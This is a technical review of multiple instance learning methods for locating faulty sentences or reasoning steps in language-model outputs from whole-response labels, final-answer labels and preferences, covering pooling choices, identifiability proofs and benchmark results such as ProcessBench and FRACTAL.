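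The formulas show why max pooling resists this. If the rejected response gains a fourth sentence with a feature of −10 and a tenth of the attention, max pooling still gives 0.88, but attention pooling drops from 0.57 to 0.33 and conjunctive pooling drops from 0.55 to just under 0.50. Raff and Holt did not test conjunctive pooling, but it can represent the forbidden rule exactly by putting all its attention on the closing line when there is one and giving every other sentence a fault probability of 1. A model can therefore pass Jang and Kwon's conditions and still learn from absence.

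Two further tests cover the threshold rule, using bags that are positive only if they contain two different kinds of instance. One adds the decoy again. The other fills the negative test bags with 35 to 40 copies of one kind, to check whether a model has only learned to count.

| Model | Standard, decoy | Two kinds, decoy | Two kinds, many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
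| CausalMIL | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| MI-Net | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Attention pooling | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Graph network | 0.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 |

The numbers are AUCs on test bags, and Raff and Holt count anything below 0.5 as a failure if the model scored above 0.5 in training. CausalMIL passes all three tests by that standard, but a score of 0.500 is no better than guessing. Neither CausalMIL nor mi-Net was built for the threshold rule. It is an open question whether any newer deep model passes all three tests convincingly.

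Passing a test doesn't guarantee that a model follows the standard assumption, since a method that ignores it and copies the bag's label onto every instance scored 0.998 on the basic test. Failing a test matters only if the judge follows the standard assumption. If a judge rejects answers that leave out the press conference, a good model has to learn from what is missing, which mi-Net couldn't do.

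### Tokens that already contain their prefix

All of this assumes that the features of an instance describe only that instance. In a language model, a token's features also depend on every earlier token. Jang and Kwon prove that features from a recurrent network, such as an LSTM, violate their requirement, because each instance's prediction then depends on the instances before it. The same argument applies to a left-to-right transformer.

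Suppose the features of sentence C encode that sentence A had a false date. A model could then give sentences A, B and C fault probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Under max pooling, it correctly rejects the response, and it can also correctly accept responses without a false date, since C's features differ there. Max pooling sends the whole gradient to C's score. Some of that gradient flows back into the layers that read A, but it strengthens the information about the false date in C's features, not A's own score. Moving the blame from C to A would not make the model fit the response labels any better.

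If the instances are prefixes, the 0.9 at C is correct, because the prefix ending at C contains the false date. But the 0.1 at A is then a mistake, and max pooling doesn't train the model to correct it. The model detects the fault too late, so anyone who looks for the first high score will find C instead of A.

Jang and Kwon measured a related effect on synthetic records of web traffic, with labels for each point in time. They scored how highly a conjunctive model ranked the relevant points, where 1 is perfect. Without information about order, the score was 0.676. Adding a recurrent layer that fed only the instance predictions lowered the score to 0.523, while one that fed only the attention weights raised it to 0.714. Keeping context out of the predictions seems to help when a point can be judged by its own value. This would often fail for text, because whether a token like "7" is wrong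 depends on its context.

### When attention weights can be read as blame

Attention weights look like shares of blame because they are positive and sum to 1. The model also computes them for every prediction anyway, so some methods divide a response's reward among its tokens in proportion to them. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), which introduced trainable attention pooling, already presented it as a way both to diagnose tissue slides and to mark regions of interest in them.

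But a weight shows how much an instance counts, not whether it raises or lowers the bag's score. In the three-sentence example, the bag's score before σ is 0.3. Sentence A contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, C contributes −0.1, and B contributes nothing, despite having 70% of the attention. *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* (2024) argues more generally that because the prediction depends on the classifier as well as the weights, judging instances by attention alone is incomplete and can mislead.

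In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) tested how well attention pooling finds the digits that support or refute a bag's label. Each bag was labelled by whether it contained an 8, a 9, both or neither, so a digit could count for or against a label. Standard attention pooling had an AUC of 99.1% on bags and scored 86.8% at finding supporting digits, but only 53.1% when it also had to find refuting digits. The researchers then added a second set of attention weights to find the refuting digits, trained to change the prediction while staying close to the first set. This raised the combined score to 89.7% and left the score for supporting digits at 86.8%. The comparison is slightly unfair to standard attention because it treats a low weight as refuting evidence, when a low weight could equally mean that the digit is irrelevant.

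Most of the other evidence comes from medical images, because experts have marked where the disease is. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) notes that diseased patches typically receive high attention, but also shows models that give high attention to healthy patches. In *SGPMIL* (2025), three attention-based models located the marked regions no better than chance on BRACS, a set of breast tissue slides.

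Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, trained models to detect bleeding in head scans and blood clots in chest scans using one label per scan. They then checked whether the models' attention picked out the slices that radiologists had marked, and compared it with a baseline that ignores the image and always points to the middle of the scan.

| Method | Head: scans | Head: slices | Chest: scans | Chest: slices |
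|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the scan | – | 0.850 | – | 0.780 |
| Max pooling of features | 0.888 | 0.286 | 0.656 | 0.461 |
| Attention pooling | 0.919 | 0.736 | 0.664 | 0.558 |
| Attention, bell-shaped | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.678 | 0.866 |

The numbers are AUCs. The last row adds a penalty that keeps the attention close to a bell curve whose position and width depend on the scan. On chest scans, the penalty raised the AUC by 0.31 for slices but only 0.01 for whole scans, so comparing the two models' accuracy on whole scans would barely reveal the difference. The improvement came from building in the fact that diseased slices tend to be next to each other. Faults in text have no such regular shape, so a language model has no obvious equivalent of the bell curve.

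Training the network that produces the features can make the assigned blame less accurate. Du and colleagues made bags of 64 small photographs, about five of which belonged to the class that gave the bag its label. With a fixed, pretrained feature network, attention pooling classified about 70% of individual photographs correctly among ten classes. When they also trained the feature network on the bag labels, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. They raised it to 89% by modifying the attention and requiring altered copies of a photograph to get the same label, which came close to the 92% of a network trained on individual labels. The accuracy had therefore collapsed because of how the network was trained, not because the bag labels held too little information. Fine-tuning a language model on response labels also changes its features, so it may have the same problem.

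Attention is most credible as blame when the instance's own score points towards the verdict, its features don't encode the verdict on other instances, and someone has checked the weights against marked faults in similar data. Even then, it shows only what the fitted model used. Harvey and colleagues repeat Jain and Wallace's 2019 objection that shuffling attention weights can leave a prediction almost unchanged, in which case the weights don't show what the model used. Removing the instances with the most attention is a more direct check. When Chraki and colleagues did this on breast cancer slides, performance fell further for their model than for standard attention pooling, so their model depended more on the patches it highlighted. If a model had learned to blame "Crowds", the same check would confirm that it depends on "Crowds" but wouldn't reveal the false date.

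## Locating wrong reasoning steps from final-answer labels

Mathematics is well suited to testing these methods on language models because a program can check the final answer and experts can mark the first wrong step. One wrong step also usually makes the final answer wrong, so the standard multiple-instance assumption is more plausible here than for most text.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gave early evidence that final-answer labels might be enough to locate wrong steps in grade-school math problems. The researchers trained a reward model to predict after every step whether the final answer would be correct, so each step got the label of the whole solution. The model's predictions matched human marks of the first major mistake on 85% of steps but matched the final-answer labels on only 77%, even though it had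 learned only from the final-answer labels.

Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. On hard problems, even a solution that starts correctly usually ends in a wrong answer, so a model trained on copied labels would flag correct steps at a cut-off of 0.5, as in the earlier example with 200 tokens. The researchers warn that their result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

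### Prefixes as instances

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* turns the problem into multiple instance learning, with each solution as a bag and its prefixes, one for each step, as the instances. Adding more steps can't remove an error from a prefix, so the labels stay positive once they become positive:

y(prefix t + 1) ≥ y(prefix t).

Under the standard multiple instance learning assumption, a solution's label is the maximum of its prefixes' labels. Finding the first error means finding the first positive prefix.

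The researchers label prefixes because the correctness of a single step is hard to define after a mistake. If one step gets x = 2 when it should be 3, the next may apply the rules of algebra correctly to the wrong number. Labelling prefixes also leaves far fewer possibilities. A rejected ten-step solution allows 1,023 labellings if each step can be right or wrong independently, but only ten if every prefix after the first wrong one must also be wrong, one for each place the first error could be.

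The drawback is that a model can label every solution correctly from the last prefix alone, since that prefix is positive exactly when the solution is. This happened when the researchers used max pooling to train a 7-billion-parameter model on Math-Shepherd, a set of 445,000 solutions, with only the correctness of the final answers as labels. On 1,024 wrong solutions, the model's average fault probability stayed near zero until the last step and then rose sharply. Its ability to locate errors improved early in training and then collapsed.

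More data would not have fixed this, because max pooling compares only the highest step score with the final-answer label. Suppose a solution has four steps and the first error is in the second, so the true labels are 0, 1, 1, 1. A model that scores the steps 0, 0, 0, 1 has the same maximum. Doran and Ray's cautious elimination avoids the problem by flagging as many instances as it can without flagging any in an accepted bag, but max pooling does not reward flagging more steps.

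### Softmax-weighted-sum pooling

The replacement is a weighted average of the fault probabilities pₜ, in which higher probabilities get larger weights:

p̂ = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σ exp(pⱼ/α).

The temperature α controls how evenly the weights are spread. The formula approaches max pooling as α approaches zero and the mean as α grows. The researchers call their training method LCA, for learnable credit assignment, because the weights follow from the model's own predictions.

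Here is what each version predicts for the four-step solution:

| Pooling | True scores 0, 1, 1, 1 | Last step only 0, 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 1 | 1 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.99998 | 0.99986 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| α = 1.0 | 0.891 | 0.475 |
| Mean | 0.750 | 0.250 |

The solution is wrong, so a higher prediction is better. The true scores give a higher prediction at every finite α, but the advantage is large at 1.0 and so small at 0.1 that a training run could easily miss it. The last column also shows a drawback of a large α. If the first error were in the last step, those scores would be correct, but the model would predict only a 47.5% chance of a fault. The model could fit the label better by flagging some of the correct steps before it.

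Small values of α cause another difficulty during training. Raising one prefix's probability changes p̂ directly, and it also changes the weights. The combined effect is

(wᵢ/α) · (α + pᵢ − p̂).

Raising a prefix's probability lowers p̂ if that probability is more than α below p̂. For example, a wrong solution with prefix probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 has p̂ = 0.87 when α = 0.2. The derivatives of p̂ with respect to these probabilities are −0.05, −0.07 and 1.12, so training lowers the first two and raises the third. If the mistake was in the first step, this makes the model less likely to locate it there.

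The remedy is a stop-gradient, which computes the weights as usual but treats them as constants when computing the update. The effect of each prefix then equals its weight, which is 0.02, 0.03 or 0.95 in the example. All three scores now rise, though the last still rises most. The stop-gradient changes the updates made during training, but not the loss or the scores that minimise it.

### The M-assumption

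The paper proves that, with unlimited data and a small enough α, the true labels are the only scores that minimise the loss, apart from prefixes that never occur. A second theorem says that if the loss approaches its minimum, the scores approach the true labels. Both need what the researchers call the M-assumption: there is a constant M such that, for any set S of negative instances that occurs in the data,

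P(a positive bag contains a member of S) ≤ M · P(a negative bag contains a member of S).

For a single instance, this is essentially the γ condition with γ = 1/(1 + M).

The proof corrects an imperfect model's mistakes in two stages and shows that each stage lowers the loss. The first stage raises the score of every faulty prefix to 1. These prefixes occur only in wrong solutions, and raising their scores always increases p̂, so the loss falls for any α.

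The second stage lowers the score of every correct prefix to 0. In correct solutions this helps, because p̂ drops to 0. In wrong solutions it may hurt, but not by much, since the faulty prefixes still score 1 and keep p̂ at or above 1 − αu. Here u depends on the largest number of steps N and solves u·e^u = (N − 1)/e. The M-assumption limits how many wrong solutions can suffer for each correct one that benefits. For correct prefixes with high scores, the benefit outweighs the harm if

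−log(α(2u + 1)) + M · log(1 − αu) > 0.

Lowering those with lower scores does no harm, because it doesn't reduce p̂ in wrong solutions. The proof also requires α < 1/(2(u + 1)).

With at most ten steps, u is about 1.10. If M = 9, the first inequality holds only for α below about 0.10. The second fails for any α of 0.5 or more, however short the solutions are, because u is never negative. The main experiments use α = 1.0, so the theorems don't cover them.

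A made-up case shows that the gap can matter. Suppose every solution to a problem starts with the same nine correct steps and the tenth is wrong nine times in ten, so M = 9. At α = 1.0, the true scores give each wrong solution a fault probability of only 0.23, and the average loss is 1.32. Giving the nine correct prefixes a score of 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.28, so a model trained this way would get a lower loss by blaming correct steps. At α = 0.1, the true scores have a loss below 0.001, and the same change raises it to 0.30.

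Still, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If every wrong solution went wrong at its first step, the true scores would fit perfectly at any α. Real solutions partly resemble this case, since Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *ProcessBench* that a large proportion of first errors came within the first few steps.

### What the assumption asks of the data

The M-assumption means that, among the solutions in the data that begin with a given correct prefix, at most M go wrong later for every one that doesn't. So from every correct prefix that occurs, the model that wrote the data must finish without an error with probability at least 1/(1 + M). The assumption is about sets of prefixes, but checking prefixes one at a time is enough, because one can group the solutions that pass through a set by the first member they reach.

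With M = 9, the model must finish cleanly at least 10% of the time from any correct beginning. Hard problems can violate this condition. If the model solves a problem cleanly once in 1,000 attempts, M must be at least 999, and the proof then needs α below about 0.004 for solutions of ten steps. If the model never solves the problem, no M is large enough. Its correct first steps then occur only in wrong solutions, so the labels provide no evidence that these steps are correct. The same happens on a solvable problem if the model picks a valid approach that it never completes correctly.

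A trained network can partly get around this. Few long prefixes occur twice in any data set, so the network has to apply what it learned from one problem to similar steps in another. For example, if it learns that a use of the quadratic formula is correct in an easy problem, it might score the same step as correct in a hard one. The theorems don't cover how well this works, because they allow the classifier to score each prefix separately.

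### How well it finds the first error

ProcessBench, the main test, contains 3,400 solutions that 12 language models wrote to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. GSM8K has grade-school problems, and the other three have mostly competition problems. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which three experts did not agree, about 30% of the total. A model being tested has to name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and on fault-free ones, so a model that never flags anything scores zero.

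*The Weakest Link Tells It All* compares LCA with five other ways of training on final answers. Most of them rely on Monte Carlo rollouts, which estimate a step's value by finishing the solution many times. This table shows LCA and the runner-up for each base model:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCA, 7B model | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
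| PQM, 7B model | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| LCA, 3B model | 48.4 | 42.1 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 37.6 |
| ImplicitPRM, 3B model | 54.8 | 34.1 | 22.2 | 12.4 | 30.9 |

(PQM learns to rank steps and needs an estimate of where the first error is. ImplicitPRM computes its scores from a trained model's own token probabilities.)

LCA has the best average both times, but its lead at 7B is narrow and comes from the easier problems. On Omni-MATH, the 7B version located the wrong step in only 11.3% of faulty solutions, while it correctly found no error in 84.6% of the fault-free ones. It has the most trouble with hard problems, as the M-assumption would suggest.

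The experiment also used some step labels, because final answers can't show which α locates errors best. The researchers tried 20 values on the MATH part of ProcessBench and kept α = 1.0, which had the highest F1 score. Several competing methods got their cut-offs from the same part. Without MATH, the 7B averages are 37.3 for LCA and 36.2 for PQM, and the 3B averages are 36.0 for LCA and 29.8 for ImplicitPRM.

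Human step labels still work much better. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7B model on PRM800K, a large set of solutions with human-labeled steps, and it scored 56.5. The training solutions also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. General reasoning models did even better. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, scored 87.9 when simply asked to find the first error.

Choosing among complete solutions was a much less sensitive test of the reward models than locating errors. When each model picked the best of 8, 32 or 64 solutions, the chosen answer was right 55.2% of the time with LCA and 54.2% with SCAN, a method that cleans up labels from rollouts. On ProcessBench, which measures how well a model locates errors, the same two methods scored 40.2 and 29.1.

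### When the labels fit the assumption

A final answer is only a rough guide to whether the reasoning contains an error. To test LCA without this problem, the researchers took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of them faulty, and labelled each one by whether human annotators had found an error, while hiding where the error was. With a newer 4B base model and α = 0.2, LCA had an average F1 score of 64.3, close to that of the same model trained on every step label.

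In this setting LCA also beat embedding, mean, attention and conjunctive pooling. Conjunctive pooling had done well on Jang and Kwon's handwritten digits, but digits don't contain one another as prefixes do. Attention and conjunctive pooling both use an attention network, which can put all its weight on the last prefix and still fit the labels. Removing the stop-gradient lowered LCA's score from 64.3 to 62.5.

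The base model and the training solutions also changed, so cleaner labels don't account for the whole jump from 40.2 to 64.3. The new solutions may have made the task easier. Zheng and colleagues note that in the second phase of PRM800K's test set, all the solutions stop at the first error. If many of the training solutions do too, a model could find the error in them by flagging only the last step.

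The proof may not cover a temperature of α = 0.2. With ten steps, the guarantee holds at that value only if every correct prefix leads to an error-free finish at least 36% of the time. Higher and lower temperatures gave worse results on ProcessBench, so the choice of 0.2 also depends partly on step labels.

A further test used 67,337 training solutions to questions from 14 fields, including law, psychology and engineering. LCA scored 46.0, and a model trained on every step label scored 49.5. The small gap suggests that models can learn to locate errors from whole-solution labels outside mathematics too, provided the labels reflect the reasoning. In this test, as before, the whole-solution labels were derived from step labels, not final answers. Both models did poorly on fault-free solutions, with LCA recognising only 33% of them as correct and the model trained on step labels only 36%.

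The best value for the temperature α in this experiment was 0.03, which the researchers found using step labels on a separate set of solutions. Across the three experiments, the chosen α ranged from 0.03 to 1.0. LCA needs far fewer step labels than ordinary supervision, but without any, there would be no reliable way to set α.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues collected a solution to a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. The solution correctly computes six masks a day, asserts that "there are 2 days in a day", and reaches the right answer of 12 masks for two days. Because the answer is right, a final-answer label marks the solution as negative, meaning it contains no wrong steps, so training treats the false statement about days as fault-free.

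Solutions with correct final answers are more likely to contain an error when the problems are harder. In ProcessBench, the share of these solutions with an error was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, so on the hardest problems a correct answer was little evidence that the reasoning was sound.

The models behind those figures date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones have the same problem. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 237 solutions to difficult physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. On *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning from a supplied text, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the right answer. Sometimes the model had ignored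 the text and relied on a memorised fact that happened to be correct.

These errors are especially dangerous for multiple instance learning because a "correct" label marks every step in the solution as correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* acknowledges that the standard assumption doesn't strictly hold for final-answer labels and tests the effect of label noise. When the researchers replaced 5% of the fault-free solutions in their PRM800K training set with faulty ones but kept the "correct" labels, the average F1 score fell only from 64.3 to 62.4. It fell to 62.0 when they replaced 20%.

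That is reassuring for problems like those in GSM8K and MATH, but 20% is well below the rates for OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The test may also be easier than real data because the substitutes were faulty solutions of any kind, so most types of error still appeared mainly in solutions labelled wrong. In real data, the errors in solutions labelled correct are the ones that don't affect the answer. If a certain kind of unjustified shortcut nearly always gives the right number, nearly every solution that uses it is labelled correct, and adding data makes the model more confident that the shortcut is fine.

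Filtering the labels is one way to reduce the problem. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used final-answer labels after a language model had screened out doubtful cases. The model scored 56.2 on ProcessBench when trained on these labels alone, and 58.3 when trained only on step labels from a fifth of PRM800K. The screening adds a second source of judgments, so the 56.2 result does not come from final answers alone.

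### Steps that repair earlier mistakes

A model can also reach the right answer after a wrong step by detecting its mistake. *GRACE* describes one pattern in which the model partly identifies the problem in a later step and adjusts its conclusion, but leaves the earlier errors in the text. Labels that stay positive after the first error don't fit these solutions, because the finished solution counts as correct even though the prefix containing the mistake is positive.

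*Beyond the First Error* (2025) handles this with different labelling rules. A step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, while one that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach counts as correct. Labels can then switch from wrong back to correct, but the solution's label now depends on how the reasoning ends and is no longer the maximum of the step labels.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes changing the instances instead. At each point, one would draw a graph of the claims the solution still relies on, leaving out any the model has retracted and linking each claim to those that follow from it. One would then write the graph out as an ordinary solution without the detours and score that. A fall in the fault probability from one step to the next would mean the step had repaired something.

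This would restore the standard assumption, because an error remains in the graph only while the solution depends on it. But the researchers describe it as a conceptual extension and report no experiment. Much of the work would also shift to deciding which claims the model has retracted and which later claims relied on them, and final-answer labels don't help with that.

Gan and colleagues build the possibility of repair into the model. Each step gets two probabilities, one of breaking sound reasoning and one of repairing faulty reasoning. If vₜ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then

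vₜ = vₜ₋₁ · (1 − breakₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁) · repairₜ, starting from v₀ = 1.

Suppose the third step has a break probability of 0.9, the fifth has a repair probability of 0.8, and the other steps change nothing. Then v falls to 0.10 at the third step and rises to 0.82 at the fifth. Step labels train v wherever they are available. The final-answer label trains the last v, and its gradient flows back through every earlier step.

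The final-answer label alone can't determine these probabilities. A solution that never breaks and one that breaks at the third step but is corrected at the fifth both end with v = 1. Step labels help distinguish them. With both kinds of label, the model scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, almost ten points more than with final-answer labels alone. But the two versions were about equally good at picking the best of several solutions, with 74.4% and 74.2% correct.

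Holding the repair probability at zero, which brings back labels that stay wrong after the first error, lowered the ProcessBench score only to 64.5. The benchmark gives credit for finding the first error but not for noticing a later repair, so it probably understates the benefit of modeling repair. When the researchers used the scores to decide which partial solutions to continue, removing repair lowered performance by 3.3 points. In a separate check that used another language model as the judge, steps that fixed a mistake generally got higher repair scores than steps that left it in place.

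All of these methods depend on a fairly close link between errors in the steps and errors in the answer. *Stop Summation* (2025) uses a similar idea, training a model on the minimum step reward instead of the sum.

Wrong outcomes are less closely linked to wrong steps outside mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model as a judge and rewards it only for its final verdict. The judge still gets better at locating first errors, because checking the steps helps it reach the right verdict. On tasks where an AI agent takes a series of actions, accuracy at finding the first error rose by 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points for two models that reason at length before answering, and by 2.5 points for one that doesn't. These gains were smaller and less even than those in mathematics. The researchers attribute this to cases where the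 agent fails because it left out an action, gathered too little evidence or explored without getting anywhere, so no step it took is clearly wrong.

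## Scoring sentences from response-level labels and preferences

Summaries and long answers seldom end in a result that a program can check. For such text, Makhija and colleagues built FRACTAL, which learns to score sentences from labels on whole responses. They tested it on six data sets, five with a label for each response or passage and one, QA-Feedback, with preference labels instead. All six also have sentence labels, so the researchers could check the scores.

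### How FRACTAL works

For summaries and mathematics, FRACTAL uses the "at least one" rule, so one unsupported sentence or wrong step makes the whole response faulty. It applies the same rule to retrieval, where a passage is relevant if at least one of its sentences answers the question. For QA-Feedback, the score of a response is the mean of its sentence scores.

A language model called Sentence-T5 turns the text into lists of numbers. A small network with 73,728 parameters takes these lists as input and scores each sentence separately, without using its place in the response.

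The basic training method, the bag loss, combines the sentence scores by the chosen rule and penalises any mismatch with the response's label. Under the "at least one" rule this is max pooling, so only the worst-looking sentence gets a push. For preferences, let s(A) be the mean score of the sentences in response A, where higher is better. Then

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with R = log s. A has a 67% chance of winning whether the means are 0.8 and 0.4 or 0.4 and 0.2, so preferences again don't determine the cut-off between good and bad.

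Makhija and colleagues found that the bag loss was not enough, so they added two priors, which are guesses based on text similarity. The first is that a good sentence resembles the source text or the question. It pulls each sentence's score towards (1 + cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity between the embeddings (lists of numbers) that Sentence-T5 produces for the two texts. This can help find irrelevant sentences but does little to catch a false date, because a sentence that says the Wall fell in 1987 resembles an article about the Wall almost as closely as a sentence with the right year does.

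The second guess is that similar sentences have the same label. If two sentences have scores a and b, and their embeddings have correlation ρ, the penalty is

|p − ab| · |p − (1 − a)(1 − b)|, where p = (1 + ρ)/2.

When p is 1, the penalty is zero if both scores are 1 or both are 0, as intended. The penalty works less well for dissimilar sentences. A p of 0.25 is supposed to mean that the labels probably differ, but the penalty is 0.06 for scores of 0 and 1 and zero when both scores are 0.5.

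The total loss is a weighted average of these parts, with weights chosen by a search. On the five data sets with response labels, the bag loss got 60% to 80% of the weight. On QA-Feedback, the preference loss got only 30%, and the two similarity priors got the rest.

The last step turns the scores into sentence labels that agree with the response's label. Suppose a judge rejects a summary of four sentences, and the trained model gives them fault probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.20. Rounding these would label all four sentences harmless and contradict the judge. FRACTAL therefore flags the third sentence, which has the highest probability. If the sentences are independent, this labelling has probability 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.227. The next most probable labelling that agrees with the judge flags only the second sentence and has probability 0.119. If the judge had accepted the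 summary, FRACTAL would have labelled every sentence harmless, whatever its score.

A new model then trains on these pseudo-labels as if a person had written them. They come only from the first model's scores and the judge's verdict, so if the second sentence is also faulty, the new model learns to score it as correct. This step requires a label for each response, so FRACTAL skips it for preferences.

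### Results with response labels

The table shows AUCs on individual sentences or steps. "Sentence labels" is the same kind of model trained directly on those labels.

| Data set | Similarity, no training | Bag loss | FRACTAL | Sentence labels | Reported share | Share above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSpanQA (retrieval) | 0.455 | 0.662 | 0.687 | 0.734 | 94% | 80% |
| AquaMuSe (summaries) | 0.632 | 0.747 | 0.815 | 0.878 | 93% | 83% |
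| PRM800K (mathematics) | 0.510 | 0.562 | 0.593 | 0.652 | 90% | 61% |
| WikiCatSum (summaries) | 0.408 | 0.478 | 0.643 | 0.831 | 77% | 43% |

The reported share is FRACTAL's AUC as a percentage of the AUC with sentence labels. This overstates FRACTAL's performance because random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, which would already count as 77% of supervised performance on PRM800K. The last column therefore subtracts 0.5 from both AUCs before dividing.

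FRACTAL still does well on MultiSpanQA and AquaMuSe by this measure, but the researchers built the response labels in both so that the "at least one" rule holds exactly. For AquaMuSe, they had language models replace some sentences or words in reference summaries. These planted faults may be easier to find than those a model makes on its own.

Two other results make FRACTAL's large improvement over the bag loss on WikiCatSum less impressive. An existing model that checks whether a document supports a sentence scored 0.639 without this training, almost the same as FRACTAL. The bag loss also did unusually badly in the main experiment, where half the training summaries were fault-free. It scored 0.605 when 30% were fault-free and 0.617 when 60% were, and adding priors raised these scores by less than 0.02.

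On PRM800K, the scoring model itself is a serious limit, since it reached only 0.652 with labels for 663,000 steps. It is hard to judge a step like "so x = 3" without considering the steps before it. More response labels don't seem to help either. In an earlier version of the work, from April 2024, Makhija and colleagues trained on about 1,000 solutions instead of 98,000, and FRACTAL scored 0.597. The model with step labels improved from 0.613 to 0.652 between versions, while FRACTAL stayed about the same. (The test sets also changed, so this is only a rough comparison.)

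The fifth data set, FiRA, grades relevance from 0 to 4. The mean absolute error was 0.304 with the bag loss, 0.293 with FRACTAL and 0.283 with sentence labels. These figures cannot be adjusted for chance without the error of a constant guess.

### Results with preferences

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced QA-Feedback in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their labellers compared answers to factual questions and separately marked the faulty parts of some answers. FRACTAL was trained only on the comparisons.

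The preference loss alone had an AUC of 0.511 on sentences, barely better than guessing. Adding the priors raised it to 0.537, but text similarity scored 0.535 without training. The difference of 0.002 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.003 across FRACTAL's ten runs, so the preferences added nothing measurable to similarity. Training on sentence labels gave an AUC of 0.652. FRACTAL reports reaching 82% of supervised performance, but its gain over chance is only about 24% of the supervised gain.

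Makhija and colleagues emphasise that FRACTAL needs far fewer labels than a model trained on every sentence, between 11% and 22% as many on the data sets below. In an appendix, they report a fairer comparison, with a model trained on a random 20% of the sentence labels. They also tried combining those labels with FRACTAL.

| Data set | FRACTAL | 20% of sentence labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSpanQA | 0.687 | 0.658 | 0.691 |
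| PRM800K | 0.593 | 0.592 | 0.599 |
| WikiCatSum | 0.643 | 0.773 | 0.662 |
| QA-Feedback (preferences) | 0.537 | 0.576 | 0.585 |

Response labels were about as useful as a similar number of sentence labels on the first two data sets. On WikiCatSum they were much less useful, and adding FRACTAL's training to the sentence labels made the model considerably worse. On QA-Feedback, training on a fifth of the sentence labels improved on chance by about twice as much as FRACTAL did.

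### Why the preferences taught so little

The scoring model is small and scores each sentence separately, which makes it hard to notice repetition. These limitations may explain why sentence labels didn't produce a better score, but they don't easily explain the gap between 0.537 and 0.652, because the model that reached 0.652 had both of them too.

If non-identifiability were the only problem, the model would still predict preferences well, but it predicted only 57.4% of held-out preferences with the similarity prior and 54.6% without any priors. Wu and colleagues trained a larger model on whole answers and got only 57.2% on their own split of the data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether well-predicted preferences would determine the sentence scores.

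Identifiability could still be a problem. Wu and colleagues collected comparisons among four answers to each question. If each answer has three different sentences, there are 12 sentence scores to estimate but at most three independent comparisons between answers. The model has to infer the rest by generalising from other questions.

Noisy labels probably contribute. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), which used different data, found that people agreed on 62.7% of comparisons when they could also call two responses equal. Wu and colleagues also found lower agreement on comparisons than on specific kinds of fault. Random noise weakens the evidence without removing it, so a larger data set should help if noise is the main problem.

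It would not help if the preferences and the test measure different things. Wu and colleagues asked labellers to consider every error they could find, including false statements and missing information. FRACTAL's sentence test counts only irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. These aims can conflict. When Wu and colleagues trained a language model on the preferences, its answers became more factual but contained more irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. A method that perfectly recovered what the labellers valued in each sentence might therefore still fail the test.

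The mean rule could make this worse. Suppose one answer has two sentences, each scored 0.9, and another adds a third sentence scored 0.6. The shorter answer has the higher mean, but a labeller who values completeness may prefer the longer one. To fit that choice, the model has to score the extra sentence above 0.9, even if it is only loosely relevant.

Wu and colleagues marked faults in only one answer per question, or 2,853 answers in the training set. Makhija and colleagues list 93,800 training sentences, which would be about 33 per marked answer, but the answers average only about 100 words. Some sentences must be repeated or have labels from another source, and Makhija and colleagues don't explain which.

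The published results can't separate the effects of noise, the mean rule and the mismatch between the preferences and the test. A simple experiment could do so by creating artificial preferences from the sentence labels, always choosing the answer with the larger share of relevant sentences. This would remove the noise and the mismatch and make the mean rule correct. If FRACTAL then scored close to 0.65, the original problem would lie in the human preferences or in how the mean rule fits them. If it stayed near 0.54, non-identifiability or the training method would be more likely. Flipping some of the artificial preferences at random would then show how much noise lowers the score.

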